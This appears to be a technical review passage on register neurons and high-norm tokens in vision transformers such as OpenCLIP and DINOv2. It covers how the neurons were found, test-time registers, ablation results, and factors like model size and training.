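### Finding the neurons responsible

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to individual MLP neurons. Working mainly with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they measured the largest patch norm after each attention layer and each MLP over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the MLP of block 6, counting from zero. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the patch with the highest norm. Their activation maps lined up almost perfectly with all the high-norm patches, wherever those were in the image.

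The researchers turned this observation into a search:

1. Run $M$ images through the model and record the set $O_i$ of high-norm patches in each image $i$. The cutoff was 75 for this model.
2. For each neuron $c$ in the chosen blocks, average its activation $m_{t,c}$ over those patches and then over the images:

$$\bar m_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{t\in O_i} m_{t,c}(x_i)$$

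3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, which Jiang and colleagues call register neurons.

The researchers searched blocks 0 to 5 of ViT-B/16 and kept ten neurons. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, the jump came at block 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out, and they kept 45 from the blocks up to that point. They kept 100 in a CLIP ViT-L/14 that serves as the image encoder of a language model. The researchers chose how many to keep, so these numbers are not evidence that larger models have more register neurons.

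The average alone could also pick out a neuron that is very active on every patch, so an intervention provides more important evidence. Jiang and colleagues copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the vector that a register neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as on how active the neuron is. In the examples they examined, these vectors had large values in the same few coordinates.

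### Moving the activation to an added token

The same intervention can move the high norms out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, initially all zeros, and copied the register neurons' activations into it. This "test-time register" needs no training, and it removed the spots from the attention maps, which then looked as clean as those of a DINOv2 model trained with registers.

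| Model and task | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, ADE20k segmentation | 48.2% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, finding objects in VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| OpenCLIP, finding objects in VOC 2007 | 30.8% | 30.9% | – |
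| OpenCLIP, segmentation from attention maps | 34.7% | 40.0% | – |

Most scores barely changed, but DINOv2 improved at finding objects because the method used for that task needs smooth feature maps. OpenCLIP gained almost nothing on the same task, probably because its value projections already filter out much of the background noise. OpenCLIP's segmentation score rose, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

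In another experiment, the researchers moved the high norms onto patches containing misleading text, such as the wrong name written on an object. The text then fooled CLIP in 7.5% of cases, down from 50.5%. A patch evidently loses much of its own content when it receives a high norm.

### Fixed biases or information about the image

Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activations, reduced the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy may have dropped because later heads rely on a large, nearly constant signal. This is a simpler explanation than the alternative, that high-norm tokens carry essential information about each image.

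Some evidence for a constant signal comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which also examined vision transformers. A massive activation is an enormous value in a single coordinate of a single token. The ViT-L models of CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four per image, although a block's output in CLIP's ViT-L contains about 263,000 values (257 tokens with 1,024 coordinates each). The massive activations occurred in the same coordinates across images, but in different patches. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, but the finding is consistent with the one on register neurons, which write large values into a few coordinates of that stream.

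Sun and colleagues changed the two largest activations in CLIP's ViT-L at layer 13, where they first appear. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy considerably, whereas replacing them with their averages over many images made almost no difference. The model therefore needs the values to be large, but does not need them to vary with the image. This makes them work like a constant bias term. One can write such a bias into a head directly, by giving it one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$ that are the same for every image:

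$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,[\,k^\top \;\; k'\,]}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} v \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the head. If a token gives 80% of its attention to $k'$, it receives $0.8v'$ regardless of the image, and only the remaining 20% depends on what the image contains. After setting the register neurons of the ViT-B/16 to zero, Jiang and colleagues added a bias of this kind to every head, using average keys and values from a test-time register. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer.

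Trained registers behave similarly. Sun and colleagues replaced every register in every layer with its average, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in DINOv2 models from ViT-S to ViT-g. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) also concludes that the models it tests need plausible register values but not the exact values for each image. Replacing registers with zeros does so much damage because those values never occur in normal use.

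Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, go further and argue that high-norm tokens contain almost no information about the image. In DINOv2's ViT-g, these tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others, and their average directions in different images were only 5.5 degrees apart. Wang and colleagues predicted this direction for the later blocks from the model's weights alone. They approximated each block as a linear map and found the direction that the combined maps stretch most.

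A small angle between two vectors matters more when the vectors are long. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by about 42, almost three quarters of the norm of an ordinary token. A linear classifier could use differences of that size, which would explain how Darcet and colleagues recognised aircraft from these tokens. High-norm tokens can therefore contain information about the whole image even if the model's accuracy depends mainly on their constant part.

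### What determines the size threshold

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested whether high-norm tokens require a model with more than 300 million parameters. Together with the earlier results from Darcet and colleagues, their findings give this picture:

| Family | Sizes without high-norm tokens | Sizes with them |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Tiny, S, B | L, H, g |
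| DINO | S, B | – |
| OpenCLIP | – | B, L, H, G |
| DeiT III | – | S, B, L, H |
| PVTv2 | b0 (the smallest) | All larger versions |

High-norm tokens also appear in some models with fewer than 300 million parameters, so that size is not a general threshold. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B, the distribution of token norms has a clear second peak at high values, and the norms are higher than those of the much larger ViT-H. PVTv2, which shrinks the patch grid in stages, has a second peak in a version with 25.4 million parameters. Bach et al. (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also found high-norm tokens in smaller models, and registers only partly removed them.

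The evidence for DeiT III is less clear. Its ViT-S has a long tail of high norms but no separate peak. Baxevanakis and colleagues count the medium-sized model among those with outliers in their main text, but they report none in that model's final feature map in their appendix.

Where researchers measure the norms also affects whether they find high-norm tokens. In DINOv2's ViT-L, the largest norms shrink in the last block, so a test of the final output could miss most of the effect. The evidence that ViT-S lacks such tokens is stronger, because Sun and colleagues checked it layer by layer and found no massive activations. Selecting a fixed percentage of tokens can make a model appear to have outliers when it has none, because some tokens always rank highest. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) studies the top 2.37% in DINOv2's ViT-S, which may just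 be the upper end of an ordinary distribution. When Baxevanakis and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures from single tokens, the top 2% gave slightly higher accuracy than the rest in ViT-S (57.0% against 55.6%) and much higher accuracy in ViT-g (68.3% against 50.0%).

Depth alone cannot explain high-norm tokens either. The ViT-B models of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 have the same depth and width, but only OpenCLIP's has high-norm tokens. The two models differ in their objective and training data, and the released DINOv2 model learned from a larger teacher, ViT-g. The teacher has high-norm tokens, so learning from a model that has them isn't enough to produce them. Within DINOv2, depth and width both increase from ViT-B to ViT-L, so either could matter.

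High-norm tokens appeared partway through the training of DINOv2's ViT-g, so training length matters in that model. A smaller model might develop them if it trained for longer, but none of these studies extended the training of DINOv2's ViT-S or ViT-B to test this.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) points to the training objective instead, arguing that whole-image labels, combined with attention across the whole picture, encourage a model to spread information about the main object into background patches. Using larger patches or limiting attention to windows reduced this effect but slightly lowered accuracy. However, the study measures each patch token's similarity to the class token, not its norm. It finds the effect from the start of training, whereas DINOv2's high norms appear much later, so the two may have different causes. The training objective alone also does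 not easily explain why the original DINO, whose loss applies to whole images, has no high-norm tokens.

A model's starting weights can also affect high-norm tokens, even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Procedural Core* (2026) reports that its method for setting these weights before training reduced the share of tokens above its norm cutoff from 2.20% to 1.39%. The peak share of attention that these tokens received fell from 50.4% to 17.7%.

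Model size or training may also affect whether the large values appear in a few tokens or in all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter model in *DINOv3* (2025), registers removed the high-norm patches, but a few coordinates still grew very large in every patch of every image. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a size-L masked autoencoder, which had no massive activations but had one coordinate with large values across all tokens. Looking only for unusual patches would miss both cases.

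### Why colour neurons need not follow the same pattern

A colour-selective neuron responds to colour in the photograph, and every model trained on colour photographs receives that information. A register neuron supplies a signal that later heads use, but a trained register or an attention bias can supply it instead. Whether a model develops register neurons therefore depends on its design and training as much as on its images. If DINOv2's smaller models lack register neurons, that would be no reason to expect them to lack colour-selective neurons too.

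The image still influences where register neurons are active, because high-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform areas. A register neuron's top patches might all show blue sky, so a researcher could mistake it for a neuron that responds to blue. Turning the sky grey, or moving the neuron's activation to another patch and measuring the norm there, would help to distinguish a register neuron from a colour neuron. High-norm tokens can also complicate comparisons of attention heads, since a head in DINOv2's ViT-L may seem to specialise in backgrounds just because the high-norm tokens are there.

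Jiang and colleagues found register neurons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B and ViT-L and in DINOv2's ViT-L, so the role recurs across sizes and objectives. They did not match individual register neurons between models. Correlating activations on the same images might miss neurons with the same function, because two models can put their high-norm tokens in different patches of the same image, such as different parts of the sky. Comparing what happens when researchers move each neuron's activation would be a better test.

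The role also appears at different depths in different DINOv2 models. High norms emerge less than halfway through ViT-g, at around block 15 of 40, but about three quarters of the way through ViT-L. The exact gap is uncertain because the two studies used different measures. Even so, it is much larger than any visible difference between the orientation curves of the DINOv2 models.
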